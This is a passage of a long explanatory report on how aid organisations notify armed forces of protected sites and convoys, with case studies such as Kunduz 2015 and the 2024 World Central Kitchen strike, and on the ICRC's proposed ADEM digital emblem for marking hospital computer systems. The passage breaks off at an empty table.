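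A correct entry for a convoy's position can go out of date within minutes. A lorry moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels more than six kilometres in ten minutes. A notice that gives a route and timetable avoids this only if the convoy keeps to them.

### Channels and receipts

Most UN agencies and many other organisations send their information through OCHA, which combines it and passes it on. OCHA does not check that each place is what its sender claims. MSF and the ICRC prefer to deal directly with the warring parties and to notify only sites they are responsible for. A commander who suspects that fighters are using an MSF hospital can then raise it with the people who run it. MSF also marks its buildings, which matters most to armed groups that have no aircraft and little use for coordinates.

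Each intermediary adds a point at which a notice can fail to reach the armed forces. Syria's government never joined the system that OCHA set up in 2014. OCHA sent its lists to Russia and assumed that Russia shared them with Syrian forces. Russia withdrew from the system in 2020. Elsewhere, some governments have refused to let OCHA contact their armed forces directly, so notices had to go through diplomats.

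A reply from the military may confirm only that an email arrived, or it may mean that planners have taken the information into account, and aid workers often cannot tell which. Lewis still urges armed forces to acknowledge every notice, because without a reply an organisation does not know whether anyone has read it.

If aid workers have to wait for a reply before travelling, the armed force they notified can stop a convoy by not answering. Some security managers in Syria would not approve a journey until the Russian military had acknowledged the notification. In some countries, the UN's own security rules have required an acknowledgement before staff could travel.

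This is why agencies insist that a notice is not a request for permission. Once a state has accepted a relief operation, the warring parties must let it pass quickly. They may prescribe routes and times, but the organisation does not need new authorisation for each journey. Chatham House therefore advises against making acknowledgement a condition of travel. It warns that such a rule is very hard to withdraw, because the official who withdrew it might be blamed for the next attack. An automatic receipt would give senders the reassurance Lewis wants without giving the warring parties a veto, as long as nobody had to wait for it before travelling.

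A central office in the armed force should receive the notices, check them against its own intelligence and enter fixed sites on the no-strike list. A senior headquarters usually keeps that list, but officers at several lower levels can approve an attack, so they all need access to it. Targeting software may also use the list. Convoys don't fit on a static list, so the force needs another way to tell its pilots and drone operators about them.

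### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked MSF's trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to a summary by CENTCOM, the US military command responsible for the region, MSF had given the correct coordinates to several American officials and the military had properly entered them on its no-strike list.

The gunship's crew had left in a hurry without the list of no-strike areas, and headquarters could not send them the list because the aircraft's satellite radio failed on the way. Near the city, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved further away. Connecticut Public (2015) reports that the gunship's new orbit was eight miles from the target, which made its targeting equipment less accurate.

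Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a building held by the Taliban and had given its correct coordinates. When the crew entered the coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. The crew then searched by eye, using a description relayed from the Afghans, and identified the hospital as the target, according to the investigation report that KPBS (2016) quotes. The intended building was about 400 metres away. It was around two in the morning, and the crew were too far away to see any sign that the building they had chosen was a hospital.

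During the attack, MSF staff called the numbers they had for the American military, but these were the wrong contacts. Lewis concludes that the firing went on far longer as a result. Lewis puts the death toll at 30, while *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, puts it at 42.

The investigators, whom CENTCOM brought in from outside Afghanistan, interviewed more than 65 witnesses. Afterwards, the military began loading no-strike lists onto aircraft before take-off, required personnel to consult them when choosing targets and gave MSF a direct line to the American command. These changes address the failure well, because the people who needed MSF's coordinates never had them, and sending better ones would not have prevented the attack.

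### Yemen, 2018

In June 2018 the Saudi-led coalition bombed an MSF facility in Yemen. MSF had been sending the coalition its coordinates every week for more than two months, according to The Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work*. Unless every message went astray, the failure occurred inside the coalition, between the office that received the coordinates and the decision to attack.

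According to Just Security, independent experts also found that coalition field commanders in Yemen "routinely failed to consult" notification data before they approved attacks. In December 2015 the coalition bombed an MSF mobile clinic in the city of Taiz, even though it was on the no-strike list and had a logo on its roof. MSF contacted its Saudi liaison while bombs were falling in the neighbourhood, but this did not prevent the attack on the clinic.

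### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven people travelling for World Central Kitchen (WCK) in Gaza. The fullest public account is the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), by Mark Binskin, a retired Australian air chief marshal. He had no power to compel evidence, but he spoke to the investigators and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone footage, without sound.

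WCK had planned to move food from a jetty to its warehouse and had agreed the details with the Israeli office that coordinates aid. In this case the charity did need permission, in the form of a live "green light" for each movement to or from the jetty. The army's Southern Command issued an order that dealt mainly with the jetty. It put the convoy's movements in an annex, which it sent out several hours later. The details did not reach the brigade on the ground or the drone operator.

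After the trucks left the jetty, a local guard on one of them fired into the air. The drone operator saw it, and the brigade's fire support commander took it as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. WCK had not notified the Israelis of any armed guards, and the coordination office later said it would have refused to allow them. WCK had a policy against weapons, and nobody has established how armed men came to be there.

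The brigade asked the coordination office about the gunmen. The office could not reach the convoy, so it tried other contacts and eventually reached WCK's headquarters in the United States, which contacted a worker in Gaza by WhatsApp. The reply was that the guards had "fake guns". The messages appear to have continued after the missiles struck.

At the warehouse, the brigade asked to attack the cars escorting the trucks. Its superiors refused because the cars were too close to the aid, and the division commander prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. The brigade therefore knew that an aid convoy was there, but it lacked the details that would have shown that the three cars were part of the convoy. When the cars drove off, staff officers decided that the situation had changed and they could now attack. They also mistakenly believed that they had seen a driver put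 a gun in one of the cars.

The cars had WCK's logo on their roofs, but the drone operators could not see it in the dark. Between 23:09 and 23:13, the drones struck all three as survivors moved from each wrecked car to the next.

The Israeli military's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (IDF, 2024) calls the attack a "grave mistake" resulting from misidentification and errors of judgement, and acknowledges that the strikes seriously violated military commands and operating procedures. The chief of staff dismissed a major and a reserve colonel and reprimanded three senior officers. Military spokesmen later disclosed that the convoy's details had not reached the brigade and that its roof markings were invisible at night, neither of which the statement mentioned.

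WCK called it a direct attack and asked for an international investigation. Binskin concluded that the Israelis had not knowingly attacked the charity, but that missing information only partly explained what happened. The brigade had disregarded the intent of an order, and had then fired at the second and third cars without identifying them again. A better notice might have prevented the first error, but it would not have made the officers follow their own rules once they had begun firing.

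### Counting the failures

Middle East Eye's *Over 350 humanitarian sites and aid convoys hit in Gaza* reported in April 2024 that attacks had hit at least 357 notified sites and convoys between 7 October 2023 and the World Central Kitchen strike. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, ran 352 of these locations. The news site counted the other five from published accounts. One was a compound of two aid organisations, which an Israeli jet struck with a 1,000-pound bomb weeks after the organisations had shared its coordinates. The organisations said that Israeli officials gave them six different explanations.

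The figure shows that notification often failed to prevent harm to sites, but not how often it succeeded, because Middle East Eye gives no total for the sites that aid organisations had notified. Middle East Eye also refers sometimes to sites and sometimes to hits, so it is unclear whether a school hit three times counts once or three times. The figure also doesn't distinguish deliberate strikes from stray shells, or wrecked buildings from damaged walls.

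Even a total would not be enough without a comparison with ordinary buildings. Suppose bombing damaged 60% of the ordinary buildings in a city but 30% of its 1,000 notified sites. The 300 damaged sites would look like a disaster, although notification might have halved the risk. This comparison matters in Gaza, where more than 80% of all structures had been damaged by the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2026).

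A better figure comes from Syria, where journalists found that Russian or Syrian forces had struck 27 of 182 (15%) sites reportedly on the notification list in eight months. This does not show whether unlisted hospitals nearby were struck more or less often.

More recent totals do not separate notified sites from others. OCHA reported that 350 aid workers were killed in 2025, including 186 in Gaza and 71 in Sudan, and another 82 by August 2026 (*World Humanitarian Day 2026*, allAfrica, 2026). The UN recorded 1,356 attacks on health care in 2025, up from 802 in 2018, when monitoring began.

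| Country | Recent figures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 1,620 deaths in attacks on health care | 2025 |
| Ukraine | 204 injuries in attacks on health care | 2025 |
| Iran | 14 health facilities damaged and 16 health workers killed | 12 days in June 2025 |

The 2026 war in Iran has added to these. By March the Iranian authorities had reported damage to more than 100 civilian sites, some of them medical, according to allAfrica's *Today's Top News*. Insecurity Insight's *Aid in Danger News Brief* (2026) lists 10 incidents in Iran in the first quarter of the year in which aid workers were killed, injured, kidnapped or arrested.

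Sudan also shows a gap in the notification systems. OCHA has mainly notified states, because until recently only states carried out significant air operations. On 6 February 2026, a drone of the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, struck a World Food Programme convoy of four trucks near El Obeid, according to an earlier issue of the Insecurity Insight brief. Armed groups with drones can now use coordinates too, which weakens the case for not notifying them. An October 2026 Lowy Institute commentary, *Drones are breaking the deal that once kept aid workers safe*, argues more broadly that aid organisations' older security practices cannot keep up.

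### Does notifying help or expose?

The Global Observatory reported in 2019 that the head of OCHA had described the UN's notification system in Yemen as "largely effective". Five years later, Ciaran Donnelly of the International Rescue Committee, one of the organisations whose compound in Gaza was bombed, called notification there "effectively a fiction". The two assessments concern different wars and different armed forces, so both could be right.

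Donnelly was referring to more than one incident. On 1 February 2024 Israeli tank fire hit an apartment building that housed MSF staff and their families, killing two people, although the Israeli military had confirmed the building's coordinates. On 8 March an air strike killed an aid worker at home, in a building whose location the charity Anera had reported to the military. Just Security found no published results from the military's inquiry into the first case, and Anera had received no information about the second.

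The UN also had less direct contact in Gaza than in Yemen or Lebanon. Jamie McGoldrick, then the UN's top aid official in Gaza, told Middle East Eye that UN staff in Yemen had talked to the Saudis face to face online. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a senior UN official had worked in the Israeli military's operations room. In Gaza the UN could speak only to the Israeli agency that oversees the Palestinian territories, not directly to the army. Trust was low on the Israeli side too, especially after Israel accused 12 UNRWA employees of taking part in the Hamas attacks of 7 October. Two weeks after the WCK strike, McGoldrick said "nothing substantive" had changed.

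A more serious charge is that notification helps an attacker. Many people believe that Russia and Syria struck notified hospitals on purpose. After such attacks, some organisations in Syria stopped sending coordinates and others deliberately sent wrong ones, according to Bebbington and colleagues. Sending wrong coordinates may have felt safer, but it made the list less reliable for anyone who wanted to obey it and gave armed forces a reason to distrust it.

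How much a notice reveals depends on what the recipient already knows. An air force bombing a city already knows where its large public hospitals are, so sending their coordinates reveals little. A notice could give away the location of a makeshift clinic in a basement, so the clinic's staff have good reason to stay silent if they think the recipient wants to destroy hospitals. If the recipient is merely careless, silence doesn't protect them, and a notice gives the force a chance to avoid the clinic.

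Supporters also value notices as evidence. A record that a force received a hospital's coordinates makes it harder for its commanders to say they did not know the hospital was there, and could help investigators or a court. But publicity about notified sites can draw attention away from attacks on unlisted ones, which are just as illegal. Some aid workers feel they must notify just to have a later attack taken seriously.

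### The loss of the American channel

For roughly a decade, USAID collected the locations of aid agencies and passed them to the Pentagon officials who decide what to strike. In Yemen alone, it sent hundreds of notices in a typical month. The Trump administration shut the system down in 2025 as it closed the agency, according to Gulf News' *USAID shutdown imperils humanitarian convoys in conflict zones*. Neither the Defense Department nor the State Department answered the outlet's questions.

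Michelle Strucke, a former Pentagon official, said that the closure recreated "a black hole of information". American forces still had the same legal duties but less information to help them comply. Other channels, including OCHA and direct contact, could carry some of that information. The gap was probably widest in Somalia, where USAID had run the only formal system that Bebbington and colleagues identified. That arrangement had always been awkward because aid workers risked looking like collaborators when they reported to an agency of a government fighting in the country.

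### Towards notices that software can read

Notification still differs from war to war. Organisations use incompatible systems and different forms, some sites appear twice, and a recipient may have to retype or convert coordinates before its software can use them. A common format would prevent many of the errors in the clinic example, since software could reject a malformed entry as soon as someone submitted it.

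USAID began a project of this kind in 2020 with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which led the technical work, and with support from CNA and Stanford University. Lewis describes a prototype in which each organisation updates its own entries in a standard form, chooses which armed forces receive them and can ask for confirmation. The system keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that nobody can alter an earlier entry undetected. Both sides could then check what an organisation had sent and when.

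Lewis also suggests using the records to measure how well the system works. Aid organisations and armed forces could track the number of notices sent, the share confirmed and the average delay, alongside attacks on the organisations taking part. If confirmations fell from 95% to 60% in a month, the two sides could investigate the problem before a strike occurred. However, a high confirmation rate would show only that headquarters was answering messages.

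The Whiteflag protocol, an open specification for coded messages between armed forces, aid organisations and others in a conflict zone, also relies on blockchains. It has a message type for protective signs, so every recipient whose software supports the protocol could receive a hospital's position in the same format.

The professionals Bebbington and colleagues consulted were highly critical of blockchain as a remedy because it does not make an armed force act on the notifications it receives. A permanent ledger also makes it harder to quietly remove entries for warehouses that fighters have taken over. If recipients can inspect an entry's history, they can see when it disappeared, so designers would have to hide such deletions among routine changes.

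In Kunduz and in the WCK case, the military had accurate information at a higher level. A tamper-proof record would have helped investigators trace that information afterwards, but would not by itself have delivered it to the aircrew or the brigade. Lewis's other proposals come closer to doing that. One is to show humanitarian sites on the displays that pilots and commanders already use to follow friendly and enemy forces. Another is to mark vehicles and buildings so that they stand out to the eye and to infrared sensors, which would have given WCK's cars a better chance of being recognised at night.

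## Marking a computer system with a digital emblem

A hospital can send its coordinates to the air forces operating overhead, but it cannot notify everyone who might break into its computers. An intruder may be on another continent and may not know whose server they have reached. The digital emblem would therefore work more like robots.txt. The hospital would publish it once, and anyone planning an attack could look for it.

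Aid organisations have already suffered such attacks. In 2022 intruders broke into ICRC servers that held personal data on more than 515,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026). In May 2026 a hack of the World Food Programme exposed data about 600,000 households in Gaza.

### From research to prototype

The ICRC began studying a digital emblem in 2020 with the Centre for Cyber Trust, a Swiss-German research centre, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. ITMO University in St Petersburg joined later, according to Rodenhäuser and Vignati in *Towards a ‘digital emblem’?*. On 3 November 2022 the ICRC published a report on the benefits, risks and possible designs, and asked states for support. After nearly four years of consultations, it chose the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), in which emblems are cryptographically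 signed statements. ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* says ADEM was chosen because it met the legal and operational requirements better than the other designs considered.

In July 2024 an ICRC legal adviser explained those requirements to engineers at the IETF, and Felix Linker presented ADEM, according to the minutes in IETF (2024). That October the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes the 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted a resolution by consensus. It encouraged the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem's development and possible use, but the states did not promise to honour an emblem. A few weeks later the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of large technology companies, pledged to promote one.

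The IETF approved the charter of its Digital Emblems working group on 27 May 2025. The charter requires the group to write three documents in strict order, covering requirements, architecture and the protocol. The requirements document was due to go to last call in November 2025, but slides from a meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026 show the group still dealing with last-call comments (IETF, 2026).

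The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has two work items of its own on digital emblems. It told the IETF group about them in December 2025, and the group replied in April by inviting the ITU to take part. D'Cunha and Vignati want both bodies involved. Technology companies follow the IETF's protocols, while the ITU's member governments could give a standard formal recognition.

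The ICRC launched the project's second phase on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and presented a prototype developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Swissinfo reports that several national Red Cross societies had already tested it, but La Télé reported the same day that testing still lay ahead. Both accounts can be true if the societies ran early trials, since the new phase is meant to test the emblem in real-world conditions, according to Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*. Microsoft is a partner, along with the Swiss and Saudi governments, the ITU, and the British and Australian Red Cross (Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026)).

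This phase will take several years. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the project as an "outstanding case", according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). The selection brought publicity, but the emblem still has no agreed standard and no treaty includes it.

### What would make an attacker look

The July 2026 requirements draft by Fainchtein and colleagues covers many kinds of emblem, including marks for diplomatic pouches and chemical shipments. For emblems under IHL, they assume that a military unit picks a system to attack and then checks whether it bears an emblem. The law obliges armed forces to check, but no technology can force them to, so the designers have to make checking acceptable to people who intend to do damage.

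One condition is authenticity, which means the emblem has to prove who issued it and for which system. Otherwise, an arms manufacturer could copy a hospital's emblem onto its own server. A commander who honoured emblems would then lose legitimate targets and might soon stop honouring them.

A commander will also avoid any check that gives the operation away. Suppose a unit plans to enter 100 enemy systems and two of them, unknown to the unit, belong to hospitals. If each check alerts the system's owner, the unit warns 98 legitimate targets to spare two hospitals. Warning the hospitals doesn't hurt the operation, because the unit will leave them alone anyway, but the enemy could treat any request for an emblem as a sign of an attack. The unit would probably skip the checks and hit the hospitals by mistake.

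Fainchtein and colleagues require undetectable validation, so that nobody can use emblems to detect intrusions. D'Cunha and Vignati point out that painted emblems already have this property. A pilot who looks at a red cross on a roof does not alert the people underneath it.

The requirement that checks go undetected has some flexibility. It may be acceptable for certain parties to detect a check, or for a recipient to hide among a large enough group making the same request. Designers must specify who could detect a check and in what circumstances.

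Under existing law, an organisation needs permission from a competent authority, such as a state or another party to the conflict, before it displays a protective emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues want authorisation to remain decentralised, with no central authority over the use or distribution of emblems. For painted emblems, the authority responsible for a hospital decides when and where to display the cross, and can change that decision as the fighting moves. A central registry would slow those changes. It would also let one organisation remove the emblems from a country's hospitals, which few states at war would accept.

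Decentralisation makes the recipient's job harder, because without a single list of approved issuers each armed force must decide whose authorisation to trust. The signing keys of authorities and hospitals may also be stolen, so any scheme needs either a way to cancel stolen keys or credentials that expire quickly.

An emblem may attract attacks, so its issuer must be able to remove it without leaving a trace. Letting it expire is not enough, because an expired emblem still reveals that the system belonged to a hospital.

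Signatures make such removal difficult because someone who saved a signed emblem while it was on display can keep it indefinitely, and the signature will still show who made it. The draft lets designers specify when such later discovery is acceptable. Removing an emblem may protect a hospital only from people who start looking afterwards.

### Proving that an attacker looked

After an attack on a marked hospital, investigators would want to know whether the attackers had seen the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish three levels of what they call proof of presence:

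| Level | What the evidence shows | Does it fit with undetectable validation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The emblem was available and verifiable at the time | Yes |
| 2 | The attacker also obtained it | Only if the evidence stays with the attacker |
| 3 | The attacker also verified it | No, and only the attacker could supply the proof |

If a hospital keeps a record to prove in court that someone fetched its emblem, its security staff can use the same record to notice the fetch soon after it happens. A military target could do the same, which brings back the problem of the 98 warnings. Sealing the record until after the war would help only if attackers trusted it to stay sealed.

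Level 3 suits people who don't need to hide that they checked an emblem. For example, a customs officer could sign a record of checking the emblem on a diplomatic pouch.

Level 1 may still be useful in a war crimes case. Armed forces have a duty to check, so proof that an emblem could have been found would make it harder for a commander to claim that nobody could have known, though it would not show that the commander knew. An armed force could also keep private records of its own checks and consult them after a mistake.

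But even level 1 is hard to reconcile with removal, which should erase traces such as lasting evidence that a hospital displayed an emblem. The hospital would have to keep that evidence where an attacker could not find it.

### What an ADEM emblem contains

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) gives the fullest public description of the format. That version, from January, expired in July because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless renewed.

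ADEM relies on digital signatures. An organisation keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs a text with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text. An emblem is a short signed text. The draft's sample contains these fields:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | https://example.com | The organisation issuing the emblem |
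| assets | [2001:0db8:582:ae33::29] | The marked system, here a numeric internet address |
| iat | 1672916137 | When the organisation issued the emblem |
| nbf | 1672916137 | When it becomes valid |
| exp | 1675590932 | When it expires |
| prp | protective | Its purpose |
| dst | icmp | The channel it may travel by |

An emblem is "indicative" rather than "protective" if it only shows a link with the Red Cross or Red Crescent. Computers use the ICMP protocol mainly to report network problems and test connections. The sample lacks the version number that Linker lists as a required field, so strict software might reject the sample.

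An emblem can identify a system by its domain name or its numeric address. An emblem for a domain name covers every address the name points to and every program running there. If the name begins with an asterisk, as in *.hospital.example, the emblem also covers the subdomains of hospital.example. Issuers must therefore use marked names and addresses only for protected purposes.

A small clinic that rents space on a shared server may have the same address as a bakery's website. Under Linker's definition, the clinic's emblem would then cover the bakery too, so the clinic would need its own address before it could properly display an emblem.

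### Endorsements and their limits

Anyone can write and sign an emblem, so recipients need a reason to believe the signer. An endorsement is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to an organisation and that the organisation may issue emblems. States and non-governmental organisations can both act as endorsing authorities.

Suppose a health ministry endorses the main key of a hospital whose website is hospital.example. The hospital uses that key to endorse a second one for everyday work, and signs the emblem for its patient records server with the everyday key. The recipient's software follows the signatures back from the emblem to the hospital, and then to the ministry. The ministry must state in its endorsement that the hospital may endorse further keys. The hospital does not have to give its everyday key the same power.

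An endorsement can limit which systems the emblems cover, how they are distributed, what purpose they serve and how long they last. If the ministry limits the hospital to *.hospital.example, an emblem for records.hospital.example complies, but one for the same server's numeric address does not, because a name never matches a number under Linker's rules.

The limit on lifetime requires some arithmetic. An emblem passes if its starting time plus the longest lifetime allowed is at least as late as its expiry:

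nbf + wnd ≥ exp

The label wnd stands for the maximum lifetime, and the two times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The sample emblem lasts 1,675,590,932 − 1,672,916,137 = 2,674,795 seconds, or about 30.96 days.

| Maximum lifetime | In seconds | Start plus maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 1,675,508,137 | Fails by 82,795 seconds, about 23 hours |
| 31 days | 2,678,400 | 1,675,594,537 | Passes with 3,605 seconds, about an hour, to spare |

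The sample runs from 5 January to 5 February 2023, which is 31 days. An issuer who thinks of that as a month could easily miss that it exceeds a 30-day limit.

Linker also defines the maximum lifetime as a whole number without giving a unit. The number most naturally means seconds, because the formula adds it to a time in seconds. But an official who entered 30 and meant days would limit each emblem's lifetime to 30 seconds.

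### Tying a key to an organisation

An impostor could create a key and claim it belonged to the hospital. ADEM guards against this by linking an organisation's main keys, which Linker calls root keys, to its web address. The hospital must obtain a certificate of the kind that secures ordinary websites, covering both adem-configuration.hospital.example and the same name with the key's fingerprint in front.

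The fingerprint is a code that software computes from the key so that nobody can feasibly find a second key with the same code. In Linker's encoding it has 52 characters, which fits the limit of 63 for each part of a domain name. The more common hexadecimal form would be too long, at 64.

Certificate authorities, which issue web certificates, check that an applicant controls the domain. The hospital's certificate must also appear in Certificate Transparency logs, public records that make it possible to spot certificates issued to the wrong people. When the hospital endorses its everyday key, it includes a reference to the log entry.

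The recipient should also check whether the certificate has been revoked. Linker recommends the offline lists that browser makers distribute. These suit a military unit because the unit can look up the certificate on its own computer without asking anyone about that hospital.

The logs prevent the hospital from secretly showing different keys to different people, or from later denying that it used a key. They also create a permanent public record that hospital.example set up ADEM. The record doesn't reveal which machines the hospital marked, but designers will have to account for it when they define removal.

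A certificate shows that an organisation controls its domain, but not that the organisation is a hospital. Linker requires the website at that domain to identify the organisation adequately. The recipient depends on the endorsements for any further assurance.

### From unsigned to endorsed and trusted

The recipient's software starts with a public key that it already trusts and checks the emblem against it. It returns one of eight results, which Linker lists in order of strength:

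| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | The emblem has no signature |
| Invalid | A signature or another required check fails |
| Signed, untrusted | The signatures are correct, but none comes from the trusted key |
| Signed, trusted | The signatures are correct and one comes from the trusted key |
| Organisational, untrusted | The certificate also ties the root key to a web address, but the recipient does not already trust that key |
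| Organisational, trusted | The certificate ties the root key to a web address, and it is the key the recipient trusts |
| Endorsed, untrusted | Another organisation endorses the issuer, but not with the trusted key |
| Endorsed, trusted | An organisation endorses the issuer with the key the recipient trusts |

Two armies checking the same emblem can get different results. If the health ministry is the hospital's only endorser, an allied army that trusts the ministry's key gets the top result, but the enemy, whose restraint the hospital needs most, may not trust the ministry. ADEM allows several endorsements, so the hospital could seek another from a neutral state or humanitarian organisation that the enemy trusts. Linker gives no definite rule for choosing whom to trust, but suggests that armed forces could start with the keys of their own state and its allies.

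Linker strongly advises recipients not to accept an emblem that is signed but untrusted. They should try to confirm the key another way first. This level exists for emergencies, such as when a field hospital can tell people its key but has no time to arrange certificates.

The draft still has problems at the lower end of its scale. It ranks "invalid" above "unsigned", yet Linker says any result except "invalid" marks a system as protected. Taken literally, that includes an unsigned emblem, which anyone could have written.

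If the hospital set the 30-day limit when it endorsed its everyday key, the 23-hour mismatch would make the sample emblem invalid. If the ministry set it, the software would ignore the ministry's endorsement. If the hospital then had no other outside endorsement, the numbered steps in the draft would make the emblem invalid, but a note beneath them says it should drop to the weaker organisational level. Linker would have to resolve this contradiction before two armies could rely on different software to reach the same answer.

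An early IETF draft lists the design's security goals as authentication, accountability and covert inspection, another term for undetectable validation. In a 2023 paper, *ADEM: An Authentic Digital EMblem*, Linker and the computer scientist David Basin formally proved that the design provides authentication and accountability against an adversary who controls the network. Authentication means that an outsider without the right keys cannot make a recipient accept a forged emblem. Accountability means that organisations cannot disown what they signed. An authorised organisation could still attach an emblem to a machine that isn't entitled to protection, and the proofs apply to the 2023 design, not to every detail of the later draft.

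### Publishing an emblem through the domain name system

The IETF group's first standard will use the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. A companion IETF draft describes how to distribute ADEM's emblems and endorsements through DNS. To check records.hospital.example, a military unit's computer would query a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. The resolver would query the name server responsible for hospital.example and return the emblem.

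DNS answers are not signed by default. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let the recipient check that an answer comes from whoever controls the domain and that nobody changed it on the way. It can also prove that a record does not exist, which is valuable here because someone who could remove a hospital's emblem in transit would expose the hospital to attack.

The IETF charter allows the group to rely on existing protections such as DNSSEC instead of defining its own signatures for emblems. In *DIEM Architecture Example*, Jensen (2026) considers DNSSEC a natural way to handle authorisation as well, and mentions certificates as an alternative. However, controlling a domain does not give someone permission to display a red cross. ADEM's endorsements express that permission directly, and recipients can check them whether they arrive through DNS or another route.

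DNSSEC does not hide the query. The resolver's operator can see what the unit looked up. The hospital's name server normally receives the query too, but from the resolver's address rather than the unit's. If the resolver still has a recent copy of the answer, the query does not reach the name server.

The type of DNS record used for an emblem therefore affects whether checks can be kept secret. DNS uses different record types for different kinds of information, and emblems could have a new type or share an existing one. A new type would be easy for software to recognise, but only someone checking for emblems would request it, so the request would reveal its purpose. If the emblem came with a record that ordinary visitors' browsers already request, a military check would look like any other visit. Jensen leaves both options open and expects the designers of each emblem to say whether checks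 must be undetectable. A separate design, Oblivious Digital Tokens, is meant to hide the check even from the device that carries the mark.

The IETF charter limits the first standard to systems with a domain name, which many hospital devices lack. It also excludes QR codes, Bluetooth and other close-range methods. ADEM's format is broader, and *ADEM over UDP* (Linker, 2024) describes a way to send emblems without DNS, using UDP, a basic internet protocol for short messages. ADEM's sample emblem would not qualify for the IETF's first standard, because it marks a numeric address and permits only ICMP.

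Even if a device has a name, an intruder may not know it. Malware spreading through a hospital's internal network may find only numeric addresses. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest that later standards could help recipients find a device's identifier. In a 2021 story from the ICRC, malware leaves hospitals alone. Without a way to find identifiers, that would work only where the malware could link each machine it reached to a marked name.

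### Would emblems list soft targets?

If any army can read an emblem, so can criminals and hostile states, and Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that displaying one may sometimes make an attack more likely.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC unit responsible for arms and the conduct of hostilities, answered this objection by pointing to the red cross. He told Swissinfo that when states adopted it in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks than unmarked ones, but "the opposite proved true". He added that time would tell whether the digital emblem would work as well.

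The comparison is encouraging but limited, because software can examine systems around the world, whereas a soldier in 1864 could see only the ambulances nearby. Visibility has not always helped even on the ground, and Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that medics not display the emblem for that reason.

How much an emblem reveals depends on the attacker and on the system it marks. Stéphane Duguin, who runs the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, told Swissinfo that aid organisations face threats from criminals who demand ransoms indiscriminately and from states that target organisations they oppose. Such criminals have little need for an emblem to choose their targets, and the states already know theirs. Most public hospitals also identify themselves on their websites. An emblem reveals more when it marks an inconspicuous server, such as one that holds the names of people an aid agency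 is helping.

Duguin still thinks the emblem is a good way to reduce targeted attacks during conflicts, provided that organisations also use other defences. It could help with attackers who would spare a hospital if they recognised it, but it would not stop someone looking for hospitals to extort and might help them find one.

An IHL emblem that anyone can check anonymously must also be visible to criminals. Fainchtein and colleagues allow for types of emblem whose servers answer only some requests, but a server can single out trusted armed forces only if they identify themselves in some way, and then their checks are no longer secret.

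The remaining safeguard is to let each organisation weigh the risk and remove its emblem. A hospital might display one while it is near the fighting and take it down if criminals become the greater threat. It would keep its legal protection throughout. Removal would not erase copies attackers had already made, so publishing an emblem needs as much care as removing it.

### What is still undecided

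The IETF group has not agreed on an architecture. Jensen, who co-chaired the group until March 2026, wrote the July example to show what one might look like. The example contains a note that the proposed data format should probably be replaced by an existing one, and a placeholder for a document defining a new DNS record type. The group cannot begin its last deliverable, the protocol, until it finishes the architecture.

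Nobody has decided who will certify that an organisation is humanitarian, a question La Télé lists for the second phase. According to Swissinfo, the emblem would serve army and civilian medical services, the ICRC and the national societies. Most international medical charities use their own logos, even where they could get permission to use the red cross. Fainchtein and colleagues treat those logos as a separate use case, so a charity's servers might need a different digital mark.

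The cost is also unknown. Duguin warned that some organisations may lack the money or technical staff to adopt the emblem. ADEM would require them to protect their keys, maintain certificates and replace emblems before they expire. A small clinic might need a technology company or its national Red Cross society to do this work, and would then have to trust that organisation with its keys.

The ICRC intends to finish the technical standards before it works with states on adding the emblem to IHL. Gisel says the law will need to define the digital emblem, as it defines the painted ones. The existing rules on emblems would then apply to it in full, including each state's duty to suppress misuse, such as marking a military server as a hospital's.

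According to Swissinfo, states' two main options are to amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already covers the blue light and radio signals, or to negotiate a fourth additional protocol. Amending the annex would be quicker, and states have done it before, in a revision that took effect in 1994. But the amendment would apply only to parties to Protocol I, which the United States, among others, has never ratified. A new protocol could be open to every party to the Geneva Conventions, but each state would still have to decide whether to join.

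## Telling a genuine claim of protection from a false one

A hospital marking on a military server could be false in any of three ways. Someone may have forged the emblem. The emblem may be genuine but belong to another machine (faulty binding). Or a hospital may have marked its own server properly, but soldiers have since begun running operations from it, so it has lost its protection.

Digital signatures expose forgeries unless the forger has stolen a key, but they expose only some cases where a genuine emblem is attached to the wrong system. An ADEM emblem includes the name or address of the system it protects, so a recipient will notice if someone copies it to a system with a different name or address. But whoever runs a network decides which machine a name points to, and the signature doesn't verify that choice.

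A signature cannot show that protection has been lost. It records what the issuer stated on the day of signing, and it still verifies after soldiers move in. Short expiry dates help a little, because an honest issuer who learns of the misuse can decline to renew the emblem. They also limit replay, a risk that Fainchtein and colleagues raise, in which someone presents an emblem again after its issuer has withdrawn it.

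| False claim | What checking the signature shows | What else the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
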